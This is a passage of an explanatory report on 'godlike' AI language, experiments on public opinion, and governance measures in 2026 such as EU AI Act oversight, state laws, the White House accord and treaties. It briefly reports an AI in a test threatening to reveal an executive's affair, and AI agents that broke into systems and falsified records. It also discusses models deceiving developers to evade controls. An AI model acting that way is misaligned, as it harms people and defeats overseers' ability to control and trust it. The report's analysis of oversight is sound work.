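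Most of the critics don't do this. Vallor agrees with Bengio that unpredictable AI in weapons and essential infrastructure is dangerous and that governments urgently need to control it. Ball thinks AI could disrupt vital internet services and perhaps help someone make a bioweapon. They object to the claim that only a superhuman machine could be so dangerous. But a reader who remembers only the claim that superintelligence is a myth may conclude that there is nothing to regulate.

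Language that puts people first can also be empty. "Human-centred AI" sounds better than "godlike AI", but the benefits office's supplier could print it on a brochure without changing its product. Green found that policies requiring human oversight can help to legitimise flawed systems, and a reassuring phrase could do the same with even less effort. A useful test is to ask who would have to do something differently if the words were true. "People will remain at the heart of our service" requires nothing of anyone, whereas the head of the office could use "A caseworker will read every refusal before we send it, and may overrule it" to work out how many people to hire.

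### Who can act, according to three groups

*The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 conference paper by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares how three groups describe the future of AI and people's power to change it. It uses one text for each group. MIRI's *The Problem* represents people who fear extinction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, represents accelerationists, who want faster development. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars, who focus on present harms.

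Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future each text describes, whose interests and values it puts first, what role it gives science, and how much room it leaves for people to change what happens. On the last question, the texts differ most over who can act.

| Text | Who can act | What they should do | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Governments acting together | Build a global "off switch" for AI development | Superintelligence disempowers or kills everyone |
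| Andreessen | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Build faster, with little regulation | Society stagnates |
| DAIR | Communities, especially marginalised ones | Shape AI research and refuse harmful systems | AI deepens existing inequality |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people make one particular change. They think this narrows the range of policies that governments consider. They see similar assumptions in policies such as the EU's AI Act, which sorts uses into risk categories in advance. They prefer a pragmatic approach that judges policies by their results and adjusts them.

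The comparison is useful, but "deterministic" overstates what it shows. A mechanic who says that a car will crash unless its owner fixes the brakes isn't claiming that a crash is inevitable. MIRI's text similarly describes a terrible outcome and a way to avoid it. The EU's risk categories aren't permanent either, since the European Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list. The three texts are alike in that each leaves the important choices to one kind of actor.

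Oldenburg and Papyshev's method also made them likely to find determinism, because they set out to investigate how the groups present AI's future as inevitable. A single text can't represent a whole movement, which they partly acknowledge by calling their study a snapshot. They don't try to show how such ideas reach policymakers.

Their result complicates the case against godlike language in particular. They classify DAIR's text as deterministic, even though it rejects that language and says that people can refuse to build a system. If they are right, a text can narrow people's choices without mentioning gods. An error about DAIR would make the same reading of MIRI harder to trust.

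### Which claims survive

The claim about inevitability is partly right. Forecasts that leave out every human decision do hide choices, whether or not they compare AI to a god. *AI 2027* describes an almost godlike machine but still makes the outcome depend on a vote. Critics should object to the omission of human decisions, which a reader can check for by asking what would have to happen for the forecast to be wrong.

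The claim that godlike language misdescribes AI is also partly right. "God" implies unlimited power, which no mathematical result can establish, and people who picture a mind improving by itself overlook the chips and companies behind it. Vallor is right that somebody chooses the tasks used to judge whether a machine is superhuman. But critics who rely on what AI can't yet do have had to revise their examples, and critics who think a system needs human-like purposes to escape control are mistaken.

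The claim about authority holds when a company argues that only it can safely build the AI it warns about. But it isn't true of godlike language in general, because some people who use that language want to take power away from those building AI.

The least certain claim is that godlike language distracts people from present harms. The argument for it is reasonable, but concern about future systems could just as well make people more interested in regulating present ones, and reading manifestos can't settle which effect the language has.

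## Does this language change what the public believes and supports?

Some criticisms of godlike language concern its effect on readers, which researchers can test by giving people different texts and comparing their answers. The experiments so far suggest that people respond more to what they learn about AI than to whether a text describes it in human terms. No published experiment seems to have tested godlike language.

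### Human-like wording

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked Americans for their views on AI before and after they read seven or eight pages about it. They recruited participants between January and May 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After they excluded anyone who had studied computer science or AI or who failed a short test on the reading, 815 people remained.

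Four groups read neutral articles. Two read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. For each subject, one group's article described the systems in human terms, and the other's gave the same content in plain wording. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group, of 97 people, read warnings about AI, including an account of a test in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

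The table shows the average change in each group's answers on five-point scales.

| What the group read | View of AI's effect on society | Confidence in safety testing | Concern about losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
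| Recommendation systems, plain wording | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Warnings about AI | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

The wording made very little difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the results are under one hypothesis than under another. For concern about losing control, the Bayes factor was about 7 in favour of no effect. Someone who had thought an effect and no effect equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of no effect at about seven in eight.

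When they combined the two subjects, they found evidence for no effect on 12 of their 13 measures, with Bayes factors between about 4 and 9. The other measure, about whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The results for language models alone are less clear. The Bayes factor for concern about losing control was only about 2, and they treat anything below 3 as inconclusive. A modest effect is still possible for language models, the kind of AI that people now argue about most.

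The warnings lowered readers' opinion of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points, a tenth of the length of the scale. The Bayes factor in favour of a change was about 147,000, which is very strong evidence that opinions changed but does not measure the size of the change.

The fall in concern about losing control is misleading, because participants answered different questions before and after reading. They first rated fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and then rated stronger ones, such as that people may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the later statements were harder to accept. It fell least among people who had read the warnings, which suggests the warnings made them more worried, but Hou and colleagues didn't test that comparison. The question about society was the same both times, so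 its result is easier to trust.

Hou and colleagues also looked for a feedback loop, in which people who read human-like descriptions of AI start writing that way themselves. Participants described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and those who read the warnings used more human-like language afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence strong, but the Bayes factor they report is 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

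The whole task took 38 minutes on average. Participants had probably been hearing for years that chatbots "think" and "know", so a few more pages might not change much. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that effects could build up with repeated exposure, or could be too small for their sample to detect.

### A machine with its own goals

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of creation framing. In its first experiment, 254 Americans read about a fictional AI assistant called Corion. Half read that Corion could turn itself on and act independently, and that it had once abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. The others read that Corion could do nothing until somebody turned it on.

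People who read about the independent Corion saw AI in general as more harmful, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Pauketat and colleagues report a *d* of 0.28, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. A *d* of 0.28 means that a randomly chosen person who had read about the independent Corion would be more worried than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 58 per cent of the time. Support for banning advanced forms of AI hardly differed between the groups (*d* = 0.12), and a gap that small could easily have arisen by chance.

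In the second experiment, 256 other people read either that Corion had feelings or that it had none. Those who read that it had feelings saw AI as more harmful (*d* = 0.32) and were more willing to support bans (*d* = 0.30). Two larger experiments combined the descriptions of autonomy and sentience. Across all four experiments, describing Corion as autonomous made AI seem more threatening but didn't affect support for bans. Describing it as sentient had inconsistent effects on both.

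These results show that people can become more afraid of AI without becoming more willing to restrict it. They don't show that a word like "creature" misleads anyone, because the two groups read about machines that could do different things. Someone who learns that a machine can drop its task and choose another has a good reason to worry. A test of the framing alone would have to describe the same machine to both groups in different words.

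How people manage an AI system can greatly affect support for it. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. In the basic version of this scenario, 54 per cent supported the project and 20 per cent opposed it. In a version with no safeguards, 22 per cent supported it and 56 per cent opposed it. Each group had nearly 180 people, so a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers were specialists answering a hypothetical question, and voters might react differently.

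### Do extinction stories reduce concern about present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of superintelligence distracts people from the harms AI already does. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total: the first in the United States in February 2024, the second in the United States and Britain in May, and the third in the United States in June.

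Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present problems such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be, although the first experiment measured only capability.

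As expected, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of present harms also rose slightly in the first experiment, by 0.18, when they should have fallen if the distraction claim were true of individual readers. Reading about one danger may make people more likely to believe in others.

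The second experiment gives the critics some support. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, and anyone who tests that many at the usual 5 per cent threshold should expect three or four false alarms even if none of the effects is real. They therefore adjusted their results for the number of tests. After the adjustment, the *p*-value was 0.051, just above the threshold. (A *p*-value is the chance of a result at least this large if there is no real effect.)

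That result was close enough to the threshold for statistical significance to need repeating, and the researchers ran a third experiment with 4,800 people. The estimate was a rise of 0.11, well within what chance would produce. The published figures imply that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely, at least for that sample. The third experiment's measure was also probably more reliable, because participants rated every statement, whereas those in the second rated one from each category.

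In every group of the third experiment, including the one that read existential headlines, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence against critics' claim that stories about extinction make ordinary readers forget about bias or job losses. But participants read only five headlines, and most were Americans answering in early 2024, before AI agents had broken into any computer systems.

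The result is much less informative about institutions. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but parliaments have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, treats Hoes and Gilardi's finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats questions about agendas, funding and regulators' attention as still open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented social and environmental harms.

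Experts also disagree with the survey participants about where the problem lies. Some interviewees in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence, although important, could distract from pressing issues. One said that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, who have written well-known books on advanced AI, tell "wonderful stories" that make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. The interviews are useful evidence of what experts fear is happening to the public, but they can't show that it is happening.

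*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down one institutional version of the claim, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment and so draws attention from present harms. For this to be true, investment must have risen, the talk must have caused the rise, and the extra money must have made people neglect present harms. The second step is doubtful. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted investors, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about existential risk. The third step isn't obvious either, since a company with more customers has more to lose from a scandal over bias.

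The same paper accepts that prominent technology executives could well distract from present harms, as critics claim, when they resist regulation while recommending self-regulation. But executives can do that without mentioning extinction, so critics would still need to show that talk of existential risk gave these executives their influence.

### Why these results don't settle the question of godlike language

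No published experiment appears to have given people the same facts about an AI system in either godlike or plain language and compared their views. None appears to have made a similar comparison for language that makes AI seem inevitable. Most critics of godlike language are worried about whether people feel that they, or their governments, can influence how companies build AI, and the experiments above don't measure this.

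Godlike wording may have an effect even though human-like wording has very little, because the two suggest different things about control. People have long experience of managing other people, who get tired, make mistakes and can lose their jobs. A manager who hears her office's AI agent compared to a new colleague may well think of supervising it, but if she hears it called a god, she may not think of supervision at all. Human-like wording could therefore leave her sense of control unchanged, or even strengthen it, while godlike wording could weaken it.

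The wording in Hou and colleagues' experiment was also easy to overlook. They changed verbs throughout long explanatory articles while keeping the meaning as close as they could, and many readers won't notice a phrase as common as "the model answers". "God-like AI" is meant to be noticed, which could strengthen its effect but could also make readers suspicious. Calling AI inevitable is a different kind of claim, about what people can do regardless of what the machine is like.

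The warnings can't replace a test of godlike language either. Participants read about real research and real dangers in a dramatic style, so they may have responded to the evidence rather than the style.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments that come closer to the idea of an all-knowing machine. They are based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. In a simple version with made-up amounts, an open box holds $1, and a closed box holds either $10 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor has put $10 in the closed box only if it expected the player to take just that box.

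If the predictor is right nine times out of ten, players who take only the closed box average $9 and players who take both average $2. If it guesses at random, players who take only the closed box average $5 and players who take both average $6. Taking only the closed box to earn more therefore suggests some faith in the predictor, even though the money is already in place and the choice can't change it. The experiments compared predictions from an AI with random ones, and the paper's title states the conclusion.

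When people give up a guaranteed dollar because a machine has supposedly predicted their choice, they are doing on a small scale what the critics describe. But the study compared two sources of prediction, not two ways of describing the same AI. And a player who trusts an AI to predict her next move may still think her government should regulate the company that built it.

### How people who work with AI describe it

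In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied the language people choose themselves, whereas experiments show how people react to language that researchers choose. They analysed about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and held 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023.

Anthis and colleagues found three main debates: whether people build AI by writing rules or by letting abilities emerge from large amounts of data, whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a coworker, and whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. They cite an earlier study of AI news by Gilardi and others that instead divided the coverage by its message and proposed four narratives: existential risk, immediate risks to society, a balanced view of risks, and effective accelerationism.

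There are traces of godlike framing, though it isn't one of the three debates. A computer model that groups words people use in similar contexts on Twitter put "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out" with "utopia" and "singularity". This fits the critics' observation that promises of paradise and predictions of doom resemble each other.

One interviewee, who sold AI tools for customer service, said that some companies' IT departments had tried to build what they called a "God bot". He tried one at a bank by typing that his laptop was broken. The bot didn't understand and told him to call the IT department. He had a reason to tell this story, since he was selling the alternative, but it shows that people can cheerfully use the word "God" for a system they expect to control.

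More worryingly, many interviewees thought that building larger models was bound to continue, whether or not that was good. When Anthis and colleagues asked about conflicts between goals, such as privacy and personalisation, participants consistently expected somebody else to resolve them. Even one with a senior job in AI policy saw his role as informing the people who would choose. Professionals can apparently feel that the decisions belong to others without believing that AI is divine.

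Anthis and colleagues say they didn't measure whether any of these ways of talking changes how people develop AI, so their study is better evidence of which descriptions were in circulation than of what effect those descriptions had. They recruited the interviewees through LinkedIn, half of them lived in the United States, and the newspaper articles stop in mid-2024.

### What the polls can show

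Opinion polls are more recent and cover a broader public. In a Quinnipiac University poll reported in September 2026, 71 per cent of respondents favoured stricter guardrails on AI. Support on that scale would be surprising if godlike language had persuaded most people that nobody can control AI, because they would see little point in rules. But respondents give nothing up by telling a pollster they want guardrails, and one may have been thinking of a ban on superintelligence and another of children's chatbots.

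Since 2021, Pew surveys have used the same question to ask whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who are more concerned has risen since then, and a change in the question is unlikely to be the reason. But the answers don't distinguish people who are tired of AI-written adverts from people who expect to die in an AI catastrophe.

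Pew's other finding, that most Americans want more say over AI in their own lives, is more relevant to control. It suggests they haven't become indifferent. But people can want control and believe they will never get it, so the finding doesn't show how much influence they think they have.

Answers about extinction also depend on how pollsters ask the question. Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 48 per cent of American adults agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction. A year later, Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated existential risks as clearly less likely than present harms. These results are compatible, because people can agree with a single alarming statement without comparing it with other dangers.

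These polls cannot show that rhetoric caused the views they recorded. Between 2021 and 2026, people heard much more talk of godlike AI, but they also started using chatbots and saw AI change their jobs. News of the attack on Hugging Face broke only weeks before Pew's latest survey. Any of these could have made people more concerned.

Comparing people who have heard AI discussed in the language of gods and creations with people who haven't wouldn't show whether the language changes their views, because the concern may have come first. People already worried about AI probably read more about it, and so see more of this language. Journalists may also choose dramatic words because their readers are worried.

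### Officials and journalists

The experiments on wording recruited members of the public, so they provide little evidence about the few people who write laws or run newsrooms. A minister may be harder to influence than a participant on Prolific, because she has advisers and hears from lobbyists on both sides. But if a phrase does influence her, her decisions can affect millions of people, and a survey of the public would not detect that influence. Hoes and Gilardi prepared the headlines they showed people. Nobody has run a similar test on editors to find out whether a story about a machine god makes them drop one about people wrongly refused benefits.

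Anthis and colleagues suggest one way language could influence powerful people without changing average opinion. A campaigner says that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate the industry strictly. People who repeat the message leave out the call for regulation, so investors hear only that superintelligence is coming. The best-known example is Sam Altman's remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This is Altman's own account of his motives, and he might have started the company anyway. But if he is right, Yudkowsky's warnings helped to create one of the companies they were meant to restrain, and a survey of the public would not have detected that effect.

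## Which means of control exist, and which were used in 2026?

A governance option is a specific measure that a government, company or other body can take to shape how people build or use AI. Officials and executives had a fairly long list to choose from in 2026. Some were already law or soon would be, but many of the newest were promises companies made about their own conduct.

### Human oversight in European law

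The benefits agent would be a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act because it helps a public authority decide who qualifies for essential benefits. Article 14 would apply to it. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the supplier to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override it, decide not to use it, and stop it safely with a button or something similar.

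The article's list covers most of what an overseer needs, but it sets no minimum time for reviewing a case. An office could satisfy every item and still give its caseworkers four minutes for each claim, though a court might decide that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" at that speed.

Suppliers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty will be hard to enforce, and that a law focused on suppliers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A supplier might try to comply by putting a warning on the caseworker's screen, but it doesn't decide how many caseworkers the office employs.

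The strictest rule concerns systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them catches eight in ten false matches, and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96 per cent. But if both tend to trust the system on the same false matches, the second person adds little. The EU or a member state can waive the rule for police and border control if it considers two checks disproportionate, although a false match can be especially harmful in those areas.

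Article 14 was supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Leaseurope, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. Stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education, credit and policing, according to the National Law Review. The benefits office and its supplier therefore have 16 more months to comply.

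The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to the lateness of both the technical standards and the national bodies that would check whether companies complied. Suppliers can't easily show that they meet a standard before it is finished.

Under the same law, organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They only have to take measures that support their learning. But the law tightens regulation in other ways. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Article 14 itself, however, was not binding on anyone in 2026.

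### The Commission's power to recall a model

The EU did start enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models on time. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have many uses. Their providers have had duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks.

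The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict the availability of a model, withdraw it or recall it. If an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk across the EU, the Commission may also request measures to reduce that risk. The AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

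A company that ignores such a request risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing to let it examine a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

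If the recalled model earned that provider €2 billion a year, the provider could keep it on sale, pay the largest possible fine and still profit, at least until the Commission fined it again. The power to recall therefore depends partly on a company's wish to stay on good terms with the authorities. Few companies would openly defy the EU in this way, though, because they would also risk lawsuits and lose customers.

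The more serious gap concerns models that a company keeps to itself. Withdrawal and recall apply to products on the market, but most of the agents in the July attack ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release. The duty to notify the Commission during development helps a little, since officials at least know such a model exists. No recall or fine under these powers appears to have become public by early December, which isn't surprising because the powers were only four months old.

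### American state laws

The United States has no general federal law on frontier systems, so states have written their own. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, protects employees who report dangers, and gives companies 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident.

The definition of such an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and no one has reported that the attack on Hugging Face injured anybody. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents and reasonably argue that it needn't file a report.

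New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers had to begin registering in November 2026. If the law had applied in July and covered the attack, OpenAI would have had until about 23 July to report it, three days after making the connection. The law probably wouldn't have helped in June, because a duty to report an incident has little effect until someone recognises that one has happened.

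The penalties are also small. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in under 90 minutes.

Disclosure laws leave the public relying on what companies write about themselves. SB 315 in Illinois addresses this with annual outside audits. An auditor can find a weak alert procedure before it causes harm, but a problem can also arise and cause harm between audits. OpenAI's first warning, in late May, came less than seven weeks before the attack. An audit in April would have come before the warning signs, and the next one nine months after the attack.

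The reliability of an audit also depends on who does it. Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed this, but neither became law that year. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their independence. SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Its original version would also have given developers of certified models some protection from injury lawsuits. This protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but if they could choose among certifiers who depend on their fees, they might choose the most lenient.

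The federal government opposes all these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order can't repeal a state law, but companies may wait for the court rulings before deciding how much to spend on compliance.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day he renamed AI, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

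Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control that the companies promised. The first is monitoring a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats. This includes ensuring that models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that problems are fixed. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside assessor, and ensures that the company acts on them.

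The first layer describes almost exactly what went wrong in July. The second might not have prevented it, since OpenAI's own staff had misjudged the warnings. The third is therefore probably the most valuable. But the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. Each company can choose its own examiner, and the public will find it hard to compare six reports based on different methods.

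The promises had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's task force. They agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for internal controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against.

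The companies also haven't finished defining the "critical areas" that their controls will monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by Semafor. A company faces no penalty for missing a deadline, as Faisal points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026).

The accord could still lead to binding rules. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. If the companies have working audits by then, they will find it harder to argue that a law requiring audits is impossible to follow.

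### Three appeals to slow down

The accord restrains how companies build AI but doesn't slow them down. The "Statement on Superintelligence", which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes further. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did people who agree about little else, including Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

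Those two conditions would give society control over whether anyone builds such a system, which the accord leaves to companies. But the statement is a few lines long and leaves out who would enforce the ban or decide that its conditions had been met. Scientists disagree about whether superintelligence is near and may never reach a consensus that it is safe, so a temporary ban could last indefinitely. Supporters might reply that this is the right result if nobody can make a convincing case for safety.

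In July 2026 the letter "Pacing the Frontier" addressed the speed of AI development. Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models.

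An embedded evaluator could see an alert in June instead of reading about it in August. METR and Redwood came in only after the attack, and their investigation left out the company's response. Someone who worked there all year could ask why staff had let a run continue. But a promise to admit evaluators doesn't authorize them to stop a run or publish what they find, and a company that invites them in can ask them to leave. The terms of their contract therefore matter more than being on site, and a useful contract would let them warn a regulator without the company's permission.

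Under Amodei's second step, competitors would agree to release better products more slowly. This may break competition law, which exists to stop companies from agreeing to compete less. A government could solve this by setting the pace itself or by permitting a narrow agreement on safety, but then the step would no longer be voluntary coordination among companies.

By the end of September, each of Amodei's steps had a weaker official counterpart. The accord included external auditors, and the companies promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, but they did not promise to agree on a pace. The United States and China had also agreed to talk.

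### Treaties and the US–China channel

After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The United States called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China, in its statement the next day, called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

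A channel like this can prevent a misunderstanding. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials could explain that it wasn't an attack and share what they knew about stopping the agents. That would help a great deal in an emergency, but neither country can use the channel to inspect the other's laboratories or halt a training run. It also works only if the responsible government knows what has happened, and in July even OpenAI was slow to connect its agents to the attack.

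Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for controls on AI, has called for a treaty that bans superintelligence. Plans of this kind usually rely on limiting and monitoring the chips that developers use to train models, because very large data centres are hard to hide, while a government can't easily see what another country's programmers are doing. Supporters accept that these plans have serious drawbacks but think an unrestrained race would be worse. People would lose some of the benefits of better AI, inspections could expose secrets, the United States would give up its technological lead, and a body with the power to enforce the treaty might abuse it.

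In a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, a critic rejects both the danger and the proposed ban. He argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity on which machines can overtake people, and that nearly every process of improvement eventually levels off. He also objects that a ban would take away useful tools along with dangerous ones, since an AI that could help design a deadly virus might also help design a vaccine against all such viruses.

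The vaccine argument has some force against a ban on all advanced AI, but less than it seems to, because an attacker can release a virus before anyone has tested and manufactured a vaccine. Improvement can also level off at a point far beyond what people can control. The critic also says that chatbots have become easy to understand because anyone can read their reasoning on the screen. METR's investigators had less reason to trust what they read, because they found records that the July agents had falsified.

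The same critic, who thinks superintelligence is science fiction, still wants experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems, under clear standards set by governments. That is considerably stricter than the accord, which doesn't require officials to approve anything. The critic therefore supports more binding control than the White House, which uses the word "superintelligence" in every document.

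No treaty banning superintelligence exists. For the United States to join one, two-thirds of the Senate would have to support it. A narrower treaty, such as the ban on autonomous weapons that the Vatican supports, may be easier to reach.

### Chips and electricity

Training a frontier system takes a huge number of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them. Governments can therefore restrict AI by restricting chips. The United States has limited exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, although Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200, a fairly powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. The limits were meant to slow a rival and don't restrain American companies such as OpenAI. Smugglers can also get around them.

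A cap on computing power also becomes less effective as methods improve. Suppose a treaty limits every training run to an eighth of the computing that a dangerous model needs today. If researchers halve the requirement each year, then after three years a run within the cap could produce that model. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or also restrict the research, which is much harder to monitor than data centres.

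Electricity supply is another means of control. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users of electricity, including data centres, to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency. Texas has also paused grid approvals for data centres. Such a pause can delay a new data centre for months, but it does not affect those already running, and a developer can build in another state or install its own gas turbines. Grid rules are mainly meant to keep the power supply reliable, so they apply equally to a data centre that trains a dangerous model and one that stores photographs. Still, they show that public bodies can physically limit the industry when they have an ordinary reason to.

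| Measure | Who acts | What they can require or stop | Position in early December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 14 | Suppliers and users, under national regulators | Ability to understand, override and halt high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | No minimum time for reviewers |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | European Commission | Risk reduction, withdrawal, recall, fines | In force since 2 August | Little reach over models a company keeps to itself |
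| California SB 53 | State authorities | Published safety plans, incident reports | In force | Narrow definition of an incident |
| New York RAISE Act | State authorities | Published safety plans, reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Small penalties |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal teams, outside auditors, board committees | Signed, first deadline 31 December | No penalties, and companies choose their auditors |
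| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside scrutiny during development | Promised | Companies control access |
| US–China channel | Two governments | Exchange of information | Announced | No power to inspect or stop anything |
| Ban on superintelligence | Governments, by treaty | A halt to development | Proposed | Hard to agree and verify |
| Chip export limits | US government | Sales of advanced chips abroad | In force, partly relaxed | No restraint on American developers |
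| Limits on grid connections | Grid operators and regulators | New data centres | In use in Texas | Existing data centres carry on |

### Would the rules protect incumbents or help China?

Critics of regulation say that large AI companies want rules because small competitors can't afford to follow them. If an annual audit costs $5 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.025 per cent of it on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million spends 25 per cent.

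Legislators can avoid most of this problem by exempting small companies. The main duties in California's law apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York has taken a similar approach. The start-up above pays nothing under either law. A small company might still build something dangerous, but for now the price of computing makes that difficult.

The objection is more convincing when applied to the accord. Six of the largest companies will meet to write the standards for their own industry, without any smaller rivals, customers or claimants. They could choose standards that suit how they already work. Critics who worry about regulatory capture should be at least as worried about self-regulation as about a law that elected legislators have debated in public.

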